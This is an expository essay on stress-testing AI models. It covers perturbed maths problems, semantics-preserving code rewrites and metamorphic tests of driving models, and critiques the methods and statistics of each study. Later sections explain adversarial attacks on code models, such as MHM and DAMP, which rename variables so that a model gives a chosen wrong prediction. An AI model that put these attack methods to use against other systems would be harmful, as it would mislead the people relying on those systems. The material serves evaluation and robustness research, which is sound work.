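The largest drops came from adding a clause meant to have no effect on the answer. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. Both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

Ivanova and colleagues agreed that this drop was significant for every model. First showing the models eight solved variants of the same problem without the extra clause helped the stronger models little.

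The dispute is about whether the rule is sound, since the old answer remains correct only if the clause is irrelevant. In some of the published examples, it clearly is. One asks what Liam should pay for school supplies now, given that prices were 10% lower last year, and o1-preview wrongly took 10% off. A less clear example asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins if the buyer intends to donate three of the loaves and two of the muffins. The intended answer is $60, the difference in what the buyer pays. Both o1 models answered $39, the difference in the value of what the buyer keeps. A person might also wonder why the question mentions the donation if it doesn't affect the answer.

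*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested this objection. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their irrelevant clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones for 945 usable questions. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was irrelevant, and only 117 passed. One rejected clause was that officials had reviewed three of a basketball player's baskets and counted them as two-pointers instead of three-pointers, which could change the total. One that passed was that some of the boys in a group were siblings of some of the girls.

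With all 945 clauses, accuracy fell about as much as in 2024. With only the 117 that passed, the accuracy of GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 fell by at most two points, which was not statistically significant. GPT-4o was also in the original study, so better models cannot fully explain the smaller drop, and the choice of clauses clearly matters.

The filter may have removed hard but fair questions, because a clause that GPT-5.5 easily recognises as irrelevant is also less likely to mislead other models. The result therefore does not prove that the original clauses were ambiguous. The sample is also small, so a score of around 95% on its 117 questions has a margin of error of about four points. When Claude Opus 4.6 judged the clauses instead, it kept about a third of them and often disagreed with GPT-5.5, but the drop was still not significant.

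### Newer models on new numbers

Newer models lose little accuracy on ordinary variants. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from late 2025, on 1,000 pairs of original and modified problems. When the model reasoned step by step, its accuracy was 1.3 points lower on the modified problems. It solved the original but failed the variant in 1.8% of pairs, so it must have solved only the variant in about 0.5%. Having the model write and run code did not make it more consistent.

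*MathRobust-LV* (2025) also reports that every model it tested did worse on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (November 2026), which uses the templates to generate tasks, described such drops as a sign of memorisation. Memorisation is one possible cause, but harder numbers would also lower the scores of a model that had never seen the original questions.

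### Changing the reasoning as well as the numbers

A template that changes only the numbers in a problem tests whether a model can repeat a method. To test whether the model can adapt the method, the template has to change the steps, which GSM-Symbolic does by adding clauses. One problem asks for the price of a 60-minute phone call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. The answer is $6 + $25 = $31. An added clause lowers the rate to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, which brings the total to $24. A second clause, added to the first, takes 25% off bills over $10, which brings the total to $18.

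With both clauses added, Gemma2-9B's accuracy fell to about half its earlier level, while o1-preview's did not fall. A longer problem also gives a model more chances to make an arithmetic mistake, so these scores do not measure reasoning alone.

*RE-IMAGINE* (Xu, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) automates this kind of change. It starts from a problem and a short Python solution, changes the code, runs it to get the new answer, and has GPT-4o describe the change in English. GPT-4o then translates the new problem back into code, which must produce the same answer as the changed code.

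The following examples are based on a problem about selling eggs. A woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, uses four in muffins and sells the rest for $2 each, so she earns (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = $18.

| Change | Example | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| New value | The ducks lay 21 eggs | $28 |
| Irrelevant information | She uses twice as many spoons of sugar as eggs in the muffins | $18 |
| Revised fact | Suppose she uses six eggs in the muffins instead | $14 |
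| New dependence | Suppose the price of each egg rises by a $1 delivery charge | $27 |
| New condition | Suppose she makes no muffins if she eats more than two eggs | $26 |

Most models, from the GPT, Llama and Phi families of 2024 and earlier, scored about 95% on the original problems. Nearly all lost around 10 points when only the values changed, and more when an added sentence revised the problem. The researchers checked a sample by hand and found that 3.3% of the problems with new values and 5% to 6.7% of those with revisions were invalid. Invalid problems could therefore explain about a third of the 10-point drop.

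Models did worse on revised problems with three steps than on original problems with seven, so extra steps do not explain the larger drops. But counting steps doesn't capture the difficulty of replacing an earlier fact. Unfamiliarity also played a part, because most models did much better when the prompt included examples of both original and changed problems.

*MATH-Perturb* (2025) goes further and makes the old method fail. It uses the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition-style questions, and gives each a simple variant and a hard one. The original method still works on the simple variant but not on the hard one. Here is a much easier illustration:

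- **Original:** find the sum of the solutions of x² − 7x + 6 = 0. The answer is 7.
- **Simple variant:** x² − 9x + 8 = 0. The answer is 9.
- **Hard variant:** x³ − 7x + 6 = 0. The solutions are 1, 2 and −3, so the answer is 0.

A model can solve the first two equations by reversing the sign of the number in front of *x*. On the third, this shortcut gives 7. The hard variant can therefore reveal that a model uses the shortcut where it doesn't apply. Changing only the numbers in the first equation could not reveal this. However, as *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) points out, the new problem also requires more complex work. A lower score may mean that the model relied on a memorised method, or only that the problem was harder.

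In engineering problems, changing only a number can change which method is needed. The friction factor for slow, smooth flow in a pipe is 64/Re, where Re (the Reynolds number) depends on the flow's speed, the pipe's width and the fluid's viscosity. For water in a smooth pipe 10 centimetres wide, Re is about 1,000 at 1 centimetre per second and 10,000 at 10 centimetres per second. At the higher speed, the flow is turbulent and needs another formula. A model that kept using 64/Re would get a friction factor about five times too small.

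*ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) uses templates in which the chosen values can change the governing equation. The current version has 150 templates, each of which also calculates the intermediate results, so a tester can check a model's working as well as its final answer.

A mistake in a template affects every problem made from it, so the researchers checked the templates with unusual care. They ran each one 500 times to look for faulty calculations, had three language models review it, and then gave it to three experts. The language models passed 147 of the 150 templates, but a majority of the experts rejected 15 of those in the first round. To check the experts, the researchers mixed in faulty templates, and the experts caught all of them. All 150 templates had unanimous approval after six rounds.

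The 2026 revision tested eleven recent models on 15 variants of each template. The results for four of them show why one variant per problem is not enough. The last column gives each model's average accuracy raised to the 15th power. This is roughly the share of templates the model would solve in all 15 variants if its errors were spread evenly and at random.

| Model | Average accuracy | Templates solved all 15 times | If errors were spread evenly |
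|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 98.8% | 90.0% | 83% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 96.9% | 80.7% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 96.9% | 72.0% | 62% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 80.8% | 31.3% | 4% |

Muse Glimmer and GPT-5.4 mini have the same average, but GPT-5.4 mini's errors affect more of the templates. All four models solved every variant of more templates than they would have if their errors were spread evenly, so the errors were concentrated in particular templates. Even so, no model failed every variant of more than five templates, and most errors were on templates that the model could sometimes solve.

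### Searching for the hardest variants

Random sampling can miss the variants that are hardest for a model. Mondorf and colleagues search for them with logic-preserving difficulty scaling (LPDS). They look for variants that produce unusual responses, assuming that a model's correct solutions to variants of the same template resemble one another.

For each template, the researchers first collect 200 of the model's correct responses. While a model writes, it represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers. Averaging these lists over a whole response gives a single list, *h*. If μ is the mean of *h* over the correct responses and Σ describes how those responses vary, the score of a new response is

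*d*(*h*) = (*h* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h* − μ).

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to differences in directions where correct responses vary little. For example, if correct responses have a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 0.5 in another, a shift of 1 adds 0.25 to the score in the first direction and 4 in the second.

The search then proceeds as follows:

1. Start with the original problem or a random variant.
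2. Change one blank at a time, for example from 6 to 12 shrimps a minute, and discard variants that break the template's conditions. Add some random variants so that the search does not get stuck.
3. Use a quick estimate based on the question alone to choose which variants to run.
4. Run the model on those variants and score its responses.
5. Keep the 16 variants with the highest scores and repeat.

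The score predicts errors fairly well without using the correct answer to the new variant. On GSM-Symbolic templates, a wrong response from Llama-3.1-8B scored higher than a correct one about 80% of the time. Computing the score requires access to the model's internal values, but not its gradients. A simpler score, which counts how many pieces of text would have to change to turn the response into a known correct one, worked almost as well (78%) and requires only the text.

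Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy was 17.6% lower on the variants tried during the search than on the original problems, and 9.7% lower on the same number of random variants. For Qwen-2.5-72B, the drops were 9.0% and 2.2%. All seven models in the study date from 2024, so the figures are weak evidence of how newer models would do.

These figures cover every variant the search tried, including early and random ones, so they understate the worst case. Llama-3.1-70B looked the most robust, with a drop of only 2.3%, but its accuracy on the highest-scoring 5% of its variants was 42%.

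Mondorf and colleagues suggest that the models relied on superficial cues and may have seen the original problems in training. Arithmetic is another possible cause, since responses with middling scores usually contained small calculation errors and the search could select the most awkward numbers in each range. The search can also expose faults in a template. If the cooking template lacked its condition on N2, variants with a part-full batch might well produce unusual responses, and a model that correctly allowed for a full extra batch would be marked wrong.

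An average over random variants estimates how often a model will fail on problems like those the template usually produces. A worst-case search shows whether the model has serious weaknesses within the template's range, but not how often a user would run into them. Suppose a model fails on 20 of the 2,096 valid number combinations in the cooking template. Its average accuracy is 99%, and a random sample of 50 would miss all 20 failures about 62% of the time. A successful worst-case search would find one of them, and the model's accuracy on the worst variant would be zero. The average is more useful for predicting everyday performance, while the worst case matters more if a single failure would be serious or someone might look for failures on purpose.

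Hard variants are also useful for training. Mondorf and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on three groups of problems it had got wrong, then tested it on templates it had not trained on. Its accuracy rose from 69.3% to 72.9% with the lowest-scoring group and to 83.0% with the highest-scoring one.

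## Rewriting programs without changing what they compute

Code is already symbolic, so a tester can rewrite a program by exact rules without first translating it from English. A *semantics-preserving transformation* changes a program's text but not its behaviour. For every input, the new version must return the same result or raise the same error, with the same side effects. The correct answers to questions about what the program does therefore stay the same.

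### Four rewrites of one function

This Python function adds up the prices above a limit:

```python
def total_over(prices, limit):
    total = 0
    for p in prices:
        if p > limit: total = total + p
    return total
```

For the prices 3, 8 and 5 and a limit of 4, it returns 13.

The tester first renames `total` to `result` throughout the function. This is safe if the function does not already use the name `result` and nothing looks up `total` by name at run time. For example, the change would break a line containing `locals()["total"]`, which uses a string to look up the variable.

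Next, the tester swaps operands, so `p > limit` becomes `limit < p` and `total + p` becomes `p + total`. The order must not affect the result, as it does when `+` joins text, and evaluating an operand must not change anything else. For example, `stack.pop() > stack.pop()` removes the top two items from a stack and compares them. If the top item is 8 and the next is 3, the program checks whether 8 > 3, which is true. The swap turns the expression into `stack.pop() < stack.pop()`. Python still evaluates the left side first, so the program checks whether 8 < 3, which is false.

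The third rewrite turns the `for` loop into a `while` loop with a counter. It is safe for a list of prices if every path through the loop reaches the line that increases the counter. A `continue` statement, which jumps straight to the next round, could skip that line and make the loop run forever.

Finally, the tester inserts dead code, which never runs or has no effect. Even code that never runs can cause trouble. Suppose a function reads a tax rate defined elsewhere in the program, and the inserted code assigns a new value to the same name. Python then treats the name as belonging to the function, and the function crashes when it tries to read the rate. The tester avoids this by using a new name, `spare`:

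```python
def total_over(prices, limit):
    result = 0
    i = 0
    while i < len(prices):
        p = prices[i]
        if limit < p: result = p + result
        i = i + 1
    if False: spare = 7
    return result
```

The function still returns 13. A question about its text, such as whether it contains a `for` loop, would now have a different answer.

### Early tests on method names

In *On the Generalizability of Neural Program Models*, Rabin, Bui and colleagues (2020) tested three small networks that suggest a name for a Java method based on its body. They used six kinds of rewrite to produce about 2.8 million new methods. In one example, the network code2vec correctly suggested `compareTo`, but suggested `getCount` after they renamed the variable `other` to `var0`. Renaming a single variable changed 45% of code2vec's suggestions, 48% of code2seq's and 33% of GGNN's.

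These percentages include changes from one wrong name to another, and the networks named only about a quarter of the methods correctly before the rewrites. When the original suggestion was correct, GGNN changed it in 2% to 9% of cases and code2vec in 10% to 43%, depending on the rewrite and the training data. All three networks are far smaller than current language models, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

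### Predicting what a program returns

In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) gave 14 models short Python functions from CRUXEval, a public test set, and asked what each function returns for a given input. In one test, they swapped operands, exchanged blocks of code, converted loops and inserted dead code. In another, they gave the variables new names that were common in real projects but unlikely to suit the function.

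| Model | Original | Rewritten | Renamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.24% | 76.40% | 75.75% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 97.20% | 87.92% | 93.88% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.24% | 95.79% | 98.37% |
| Nemotron 14B | 68.63% | 57.87% | 66.13% |

Gemini 3 Pro's small drop after renaming was not statistically significant. GPT-5.2 dropped by about 23 points, which suggests that it relied heavily on the wording of the code, but another result in the paper casts doubt on this.

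The researchers also ran the original functions and inputs with a longer prompt that told the models to track data types and report errors. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 99.12% to 76.17%. When they kept the functions and changed only the inputs, it scored 79.61% with the shorter prompt and 75.98% with the longer one. GPT-5.2 scored between about 76% and 80% in every condition except the one where the function, input and prompt all matched the published test.

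The model may have memorised answers in that exact form. The high-scoring run may also have differed from the others in some unreported way, such as how much the model reasoned before answering. In either case, the 23-point drop does not measure sensitivity to rewriting alone.

The setup may also explain why GPT-5 Nano, a smaller and older model, did better than GPT-5.2 on the altered functions. Spiess and colleagues used each model's default settings, which can differ in how much reasoning they allow. The prompt also told the models to output no extra information, which discouraged them from writing out their working. The researchers instead suggest that GPT-5 Nano is a compressed version of GPT-5 and that compression made it more stable, but they did not test this.

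The requested answer format clearly affected another result. For inputs that made a function crash, GPT-5.2 named the right error 15% of the time when the prompt asked for an output value and 81% of the time when it mentioned errors and gave an example.

Changing a function's input usually changes the correct output, but the tester can get the new output by running the function. Testing a model on several inputs per function is stricter than using a single published input. With the first prompt, Gemini 3 Pro predicted the output correctly for every tested input on 97% of the functions, and GPT-5.2 on 56%.

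### Rewriting whole projects

In *A Jagged Frontier*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) rewrote whole software projects and asked coding agents to fix reported bugs in them. Each agent combined a model (Claude Opus 4.5, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.5 or Qwen 3.6-27B) with one of two scaffolds, the software that lets a model read files and run commands. Some of the 14 rewrites added decoys. For example, one added an unused method named after a method in the bug report, so that the agent would find it when searching the project.

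For each of 54 bugs, the researchers ran each agent 20 times on the original project and once on each of 20 rewritten versions. They did not change the test files, so every fix had to pass the same tests. If an agent fixes a bug half the time, its success rates in two sets of 20 runs will typically differ by about 16 percentage points by chance. Averaging over the 26 or 28 bugs in each test set reduces this chance difference to about 3 points.

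The largest average drop was 6.7 points, and drops were statistically significant in six of the 16 combinations of model, scaffold and test set. Rewriting also increased some agents' steps by up to 9.9% and their costs by up to 22.9%. Qwen was among the most robust models with one scaffold on one test set but the most affected with the other scaffold, so the results do not support ranking the models by robustness.

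These drops are much smaller than GPT-5.2's on CRUXEval, but an agent can run the code, test its own fix and undo the rewriting, while a model predicting an output cannot. When a project contained too many decoys, agents often noticed and restored the original version, so the researchers limited their number.

A rewrite can raise a model's average accuracy while making many of its correct answers wrong. In *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations*, Aditi (2026) asked two small models to write formal statements of when a circuit should assign each value. Renaming the signals raised the accuracy of one model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, from 53.9% to 63.7% on 295 assignments. The rates imply that 31 of the originally correct answers (19.5%) became wrong, while about 60 wrong answers became right.

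### Looking for memorised bug fixes

Like templates, rewriting can help show whether a model is recalling a published answer, in this case a bug fix. The rewritten code looks less familiar but needs an equivalent fix.

*A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* (De Koning, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) compares two collections of Java bugs. Defects4J is old and widely copied, so models have probably seen many of its fixes. GitBug-Java contains bugs from 2023. The researchers used nine rewrites that people had judged natural, such as renaming variables with synonyms and putting an `else if` inside a separate `else` block. They prompted each model ten times per version and counted the repair as successful if at least one proposed fix passed all the project's tests.

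| Model | Defects4J: original → rewritten | GitBug-Java: original → rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% → 72.4% | 68.1% → 68.4% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% → 61.9% | 50.6% → 52.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 57.2% → 51.4% | 55.3% → 46.7% |

All seven models did significantly worse on the rewritten Defects4J bugs. Llama 3.1 8B dropped the most, by 16 points. None of the three models in the table changed significantly on GitBug-Java. This pattern fits memorisation, but the experiment's design exaggerates the drops.

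The percentages cover only bugs that a model fixed at least once in ten attempts on the original code. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of fixing a certain kind of bug on each attempt. It will fix about 40% of such bugs at least once in ten attempts, and its average success rate on that 40% will be about 12.5%. If it attempted the same bugs again, unedited, the rate would fall back to 5%. This effect could explain all of the drop from 13.9% to 6.1% for StarCoder2, the weakest model. It matters much less for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which fixed most of its bugs repeatedly.

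Some individual results are unlikely to be due to chance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixed one bug in all ten attempts on the original code and in none after the rewrite. If the rewrite made no difference, a result this extreme in that direction would have a probability of at most 1 in 184,756, so it would be unlikely to occur even once among the 409 bugs in Claude's results.

GitBug-Java is also a weak comparison. The three models could fix only 37, 17 and 15 of its bugs, too few to detect a drop of a few points. According to the paper, their training data ends in October or November 2023, so the models may have seen many of these bugs too.

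For the four open models, the researchers had a more direct measure of familiarity. *Negative log-likelihood* measures how surprising a text is to a model:

NLL = −log p(next token | preceding text),

averaged over all the tokens (words or parts of words). A low value means that the model found the text easy to predict. Among the more familiar half of the bugs, success rates tended to fall further when the original file had a lower NLL. The correlations were modest, from 0.17 for Llama to 0.40 for StarCoder2, and StarCoder2's was not statistically significant. NLL is also an indirect measure, because it covers the file containing the bug and not the fix. A model may find a file predictable because its style is common, even if it has never seen that file.

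### When a "safe" rewrite changes the program

Published rewrites that are meant to preserve a program's behaviour often change it. Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, found 94 rewrites in 28 papers and tried 39 of them on functions in C and C++. They checked up to 20 rewritten functions by hand for each rewrite and rejected it if any function behaved differently, which left 16 of the 39.

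One faulty rewrite moved the declaration of a loop counter into the first loop that used it, so the counter no longer existed in a second loop that needed it. A renaming tool failed on functions that contained assembly code, a lower-level language that the tool did not handle. Some rewrites that had worked on the programs in the original papers failed on the programs here.

The check rejected a rewrite for a single error, so the 23 rejected rewrites may have worked on most functions. But a rewrite that breaks 5% of functions has a 36% chance of passing a check of 20 functions, so some of the 16 rewrites that passed may be faulty. None of those 16 came from NatGen, the project whose rewrites Spiess and colleagues later followed for Python. However, Spiess and colleagues ran each rewritten function on the original input to confirm that the output was the same.

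Some errors are visible in a rule's description. CoCoFuzzing, a testing program described by Wei, Huang and colleagues (2021), can duplicate an assignment if the line does not call a method. This is harmless for `x = 5`, but the condition also allows `total = total + p`. Duplicating that line would make the example function count every price twice and return 26 instead of 13.

Another of its rules adds a number to a value and then subtracts it again, which changes nothing in ordinary arithmetic. But computers round decimal fractions, so in Python `0.3 + 0.1 - 0.1` gives 0.30000000000000004. With 1.0 in place of 0.3, the result is exactly 1.0, so a test that used only 1.0 would miss the problem.

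A rewrite that passes every test may still change what a program computes on untested inputs. Mahmud and colleagues applied each of their 14 rewrites wherever possible in three projects with almost 43,000 tests in total, and every test gave the same result as before. This is strong evidence that the rewrites preserve ordinary behaviour. However, they did not rerun the tests on every finished variant, so an error that arose only when rewrites were combined could have gone unnoticed.

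A program can easily prove whether two conditions made up of true-or-false signals are equivalent by trying every combination. Aditi's program does this for up to 16 basic conditions (65,536 combinations) to decide whether a model's answer is equivalent to the reference. The proof assumes that every signal is either true or false, but a signal in a hardware simulation can also be unknown or disconnected.

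No program can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent, but a tester can prove that a particular rewrite preserves what a program computes under stated conditions. A tool then has to check those conditions each time it applies the rewrite. Hort and colleagues call for a shared library of rewrites that have been proved correct in this way.

How much checking a rewritten program needs depends on what the model is asked to do. If the model has to predict the output for one input, running the rewritten function on that input gives the correct label, even if the rewrite changed the function's behaviour on other inputs. If the model has to find a security flaw or decide whether two programs are equivalent, the correct answer could depend on an input that wasn't tested.

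### Letting a language model invent rewrites

Most testers use the same few rewrites, such as renaming variables and converting loops. Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues (2025), in *Auto-SPT*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro generate new ones and write the programs that apply them. They used the rewrites to test *clone detectors*, models that predict whether two pieces of code do the same thing.

The process has three steps:

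1. Gemini reads five programs and describes a rewrite that would work on all of them and differs from those already on a list. The researchers repeated this to collect 20 rewrites.
2. Gemini writes 20 candidate programs to carry out each rewrite, and Auto-SPT keeps the one with the highest score.
3. Auto-SPT combines rewrites. At each round, it applies every rewrite to its current best versions, discards results that fail the original program's tests, and keeps the five that the detector considers least like the original.

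The score in the second step is

R(T) = (1/n) Σᵢ A(xᵢ, T(xᵢ)) · L(xᵢ, T(xᵢ)).

Here *T* is a candidate and the *xᵢ* are *n* sample programs. A is 1 if the rewritten program passes the tests and 0 if it fails, and L is the detector's distance between the two versions, from 0 to 1. A strong but unreliable candidate can score higher than a weaker, more reliable one. A candidate that works on 500 of 1,000 programs with an average distance of 0.6 scores 0.30, while one that works on 800 with an average distance of 0.3 scores 0.24.

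One of the new rewrites is called "Conditional Expression Vectorization with Boolean Masking". In the example function, this might mean replacing the `if` line with `total = total + p * (p > limit)`, since Python treats true as 1 and false as 0. This rewrite succeeded on 193 of 1,000 programs, meaning that it changed them and they still passed their tests. The most widely usable rewrite succeeded on 840 programs, and the least widely usable on 11.

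A perfect detector would give every equivalent version of a program a distance of 0. After ten rounds of search on the detector EmbeddingGemma, four conventional rewrites written by people produced an average distance of 0.285, while 20 new ones from Gemini produced 0.803. Part of the difference comes from having more rewrites to choose from, but 20 Gemini-written versions of the four conventional rewrites reached only 0.390, so new kinds of rewrite mattered more than more versions of the old ones.

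The search could also favour rewrites that change a program's behaviour in ways the tests miss, because a good detector should label the two versions as different. Some of the detector's apparent errors could therefore be correct answers. Checking the highest-scoring variants on additional inputs would help show how often this happens.

### Choosing which rewrite to apply

Mahmud and colleagues chose rewrites at random. A search guided by the model's answers could find variants that cause larger drops.

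The Metropolis–Hastings Modifier (MHM), from 2020, uses the model's confidence to guide random renaming. As *Poisoned Source Code Detection in Code Models* (2025) describes it, MHM picks a name in the program, proposes a replacement, and then accepts or rejects it according to the model's probabilities. If *p* is the model's confidence in the correct answer before the change and *p′* its confidence afterwards, a rule of this type accepts the new name with probability

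min(1, (1 − *p′*) / (1 − *p*)).

If confidence falls from 0.90 to 0.80, the rule always accepts the change. If confidence rises to 0.95, the rule accepts it half the time, which helps the search escape dead ends. MHM needs the model's probabilities but not its gradients. *Security of Language Models for Code* (2024) reports success rates of 46.4% and 54.7% against two early code classifiers. The replacement names often look strange, and *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (2022) objects that developers would not accept such code.

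CoCoFuzzing instead applies each of its ten rewrites to a program and keeps the version that activates the most new *neurons*, the network's individual units. It repeats this up to three times, a limit meant to keep the share of added code below about 30%. The idea comes from ordinary software testing, where testers look for inputs that run new parts of a program.

Guided choice lowered scores further than random choice on all three networks that Wei and colleagues tested. For NeuralCodeSum, which summarizes code, random rewrites lowered the score from 40.8 to 8.6, and guided ones lowered it to 6.2. But inserting one unreachable `if` statement into each program, which doesn't require measuring any neurons, lowered it to 6.0. On the other two networks, guided choice lowered scores further than any single rewrite.

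DAMP, introduced by Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019) in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, uses gradients to choose a new variable name. A tester cannot make a name slightly different in the way that a pixel can become slightly brighter. DAMP therefore represents the name as a list, *v*, with one entry for every name the model knows. The entry for the current name is 1 and the rest are 0. DAMP then computes how the loss for a chosen wrong answer, *t*, would change if each entry increased slightly, and picks the name with the most negative value:

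new name = the *j* that minimises ∂L(θ, x, t) / ∂vⱼ.

Suppose the values are 0.2 for `array`, −0.1 for `items` and −1.5 for `ttypes`. DAMP picks `ttypes`, renames the variable throughout the program and runs the model again to check the result. The check is necessary because the gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, and DAMP has replaced the whole name. If the model still doesn't give the wrong answer, DAMP repeats the process.

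In one test, code2vec correctly predicted the name `sort` for a sorting function with 98.54% confidence. After DAMP renamed `array` to `ttypes`, the model predicted `contains` with 99.97% confidence. DAMP can also add an unused variable with a chosen name. Adding one called `upperhexdigits` made the model predict `escape`. Across several small networks, DAMP caused a specific wrong prediction, chosen beforehand, up to 89% of the time and any wrong prediction up to 94%.

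DAMP combines a gradient search, which selects the name to use, with a symbolic renaming rule, which preserves the label. It can replace a name with a completely different one as long as the renaming meets its conditions, whereas an attack on pixels has to keep the change small. Yefet and colleagues used only renaming and adding unused variables because other rewrites, such as reordering statements, require a deeper analysis of the program to confirm they are safe.

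DAMP needs the gradients of the tested model or a similar one, so a tester who can see only the model's answers would first have to build an imitation of it. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (2025) describes a later version of MHM that combines the two approaches by using gradients to help select new names.

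## Rules and solved constraints for images and tables

A rule for editing a photograph can refer to the scene or to the network that reads the image, since a photograph has no variable names or operators to rewrite. One rule about the scene is that a car should slow down if a pedestrian appears beside the road. To use the network instead, a tester can write its arithmetic as constraints and have a solver find an image that activates a chosen part of it. Solvers can also produce new rows for a table, such as loan applications, with added constraints that rule out impossible records.

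### Fog, rain and small rotations

Early tests of driving models changed the viewing conditions but not the contents of the scene. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) built DeepTest, which applied nine kinds of change to road images, including blur, rotation, fog and rain. They tested three models that predict a steering angle. Fog doesn't move the road, so the correct angle should stay about the same. DeepTest reported an error when

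(θ̂ − θ′)² > λ · MSE.

Here θ̂ is the correct angle recorded for the seed, θ′ is the model's prediction for the changed image, and MSE is the model's mean squared error on unchanged images. The tester chooses the tolerance λ.

DeepTest tolerated large steering errors. The models' steering scale ran from −1 to 1, with 1 standing for 25 degrees. For a model with an MSE of 0.06, setting λ to 5 allows an error of √0.3. This is about 0.55 on that scale, or nearly 14 degrees. DeepTest therefore missed many errors that would matter on a road, but the errors it reported were large.

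At this setting it reported 6,339 errors. The researchers looked through the images and judged 130 of these to be false alarms. One model's errors in fog accounted for 4,112 of the total. All three models came from a 2016 competition, so these results are dated.

Some changes alter the correct answer. For example, the original steering angle may be wrong after an image is rotated by 30 degrees. DeepTest therefore kept a simple change, such as a rotation of a given size, only if the model's average error on the changed images stayed close to its original error. This filter can hide real faults. If a model fails on nearly all darkened images, DeepTest discards darkening instead of reporting the failure. DeepTest did not apply the filter to fog and rain, which produced 82% of the reported errors.

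### From a traffic rule to an edited image

Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *A Declarative Metamorphic Testing Framework for Autonomous Driving*, introduced RMT, which lets a tester write rules about the scene in English. Suppose the rule is that if a pedestrian appears on the roadside, the car should slow down by at least 30%. RMT processes it as follows:

1. **Element:** match the nouns to a list of things found in road scenes, such as lanes, signs and vehicles. "Person" would match "pedestrian" too.
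2. **Edit:** match the verb to one of three operations: add, remove or replace. "Appears" becomes "add".
3. **Check:** turn the second half of the rule into a formula. If *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the predicted speeds before and after the edit, the model passes when (*x*₁ − *x*₂)/*x*₁ ≥ 30%.
4. **Image:** take a pedestrian cut out of another photograph, slide it sideways to the edge of the road, and paste it in. Skip the image if something already occupies that spot.

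If the model predicts 50 km/h for the original, it must predict 35 km/h or less for the edited version.

The researchers wrote seven rules and applied them to 942 road images, which gave 3,846 test cases. They tested three network designs and trained each one to predict speed and steering. The table shows how often the predictions broke a rule.

| Edit and required response | Epoch | VGG16 | ResNet101 |
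|---|---|---|---|
| Add a pedestrian: slow down | 55.3% | 8.6% | 12.8% |
| Add a pedestrian: slow down by at least 10% | 96.8% | 88.7% | 88.9% |
| Add a pedestrian, then move them closer: slow down, then slow down more | 71.3% | 34.3% | 22.1% |
| Change day to night: slow down | 93.1% | 29.0% | 24.0% |
| Remove lane lines: keep steering the same | 0% | 16.0% | 0% |
| Replace buildings with trees: keep steering the same | 1.5% | 42.4% | 0% |

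Most of the slowing was slight. VGG16 lowered its predicted speed for 91% of the images with an added pedestrian, but by 10% or more for only 11%. The weaker rule accepts any decrease, so a model whose predictions moved up or down at random would pass it half the time, slightly more often than Epoch, which passed 45% of the time.

A model whose output never changed after an edit would pass all the steering rules and fail all the slowing rules. Epoch came closest to that pattern, so its perfect score on lane lines is weak evidence that it drives well. Testers learn more when they use both rules that require a change and rules that forbid one.

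Combining rules makes a test stricter. When the pedestrian moves closer, the three predicted speeds must satisfy *x*₁ > *x*₂ > *x*₃. Three different speeds in random order would satisfy this one time in six, whereas two speeds would be in the required order one time in two. Even a model that responded at random would therefore violate a combined rule more often, though Deng and colleagues take the extra violations as a sign of hidden faults. The main advantage of combining rules is that a pass is better evidence that the model responded to the pedestrian.

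The English rules also omit conditions that a driver would take for granted. One rule requires the car to slow down when a speed limit sign appears, but a driver going 40 km/h has no reason to brake for a limit of 60. The pedestrian rule fails for a car that has already stopped.

### What drivers thought of the tests

To check whether the edited images looked real and the reported errors were genuine, the researchers recruited 64 people online and excluded those with less than a year's driving experience. The participants rated 345 pairs of images, and VGG16's predictions for them, on scales from 1 to 7.

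Pasting in pedestrians and signs, the simplest technique, produced the most realistic images, with an average realism score of about 6. The average was above 5 for missing lane lines and night scenes, and 4.7 for buildings replaced with trees.

The ratings of the predictions are less favourable to RMT. For the pedestrian, sign and lane-line rules, the predictions that broke a rule had a median rating of 6, meaning that most drivers found them reasonable. Average ratings were 5 for the night rule and 4 for the tree rule. The paper concludes that people consistently regarded the violations as potential errors. Its data do not support this, but they are also too limited to show the opposite. Only about 5% of the pedestrian pairs in the survey were violations, and the drivers often disagreed. Their average agreement on whether a prediction was reasonable was 0.37, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect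 agreement.

The drivers may have applied a looser rule than the researchers did, since people often pass someone on the pavement without braking. If so, many of the violations were false alarms caused by the rule rather than the image.

### When a generator paints the scene

RMT can paste a pedestrian into a photograph and leave the other pixels unchanged. Removing an object leaves a gap to fill, so for removals and replacements RMT uses a map that labels each pixel as road, building, lane line and so on. To remove lane lines, it relabels them as road, and a generative network then produces a new image from the map.

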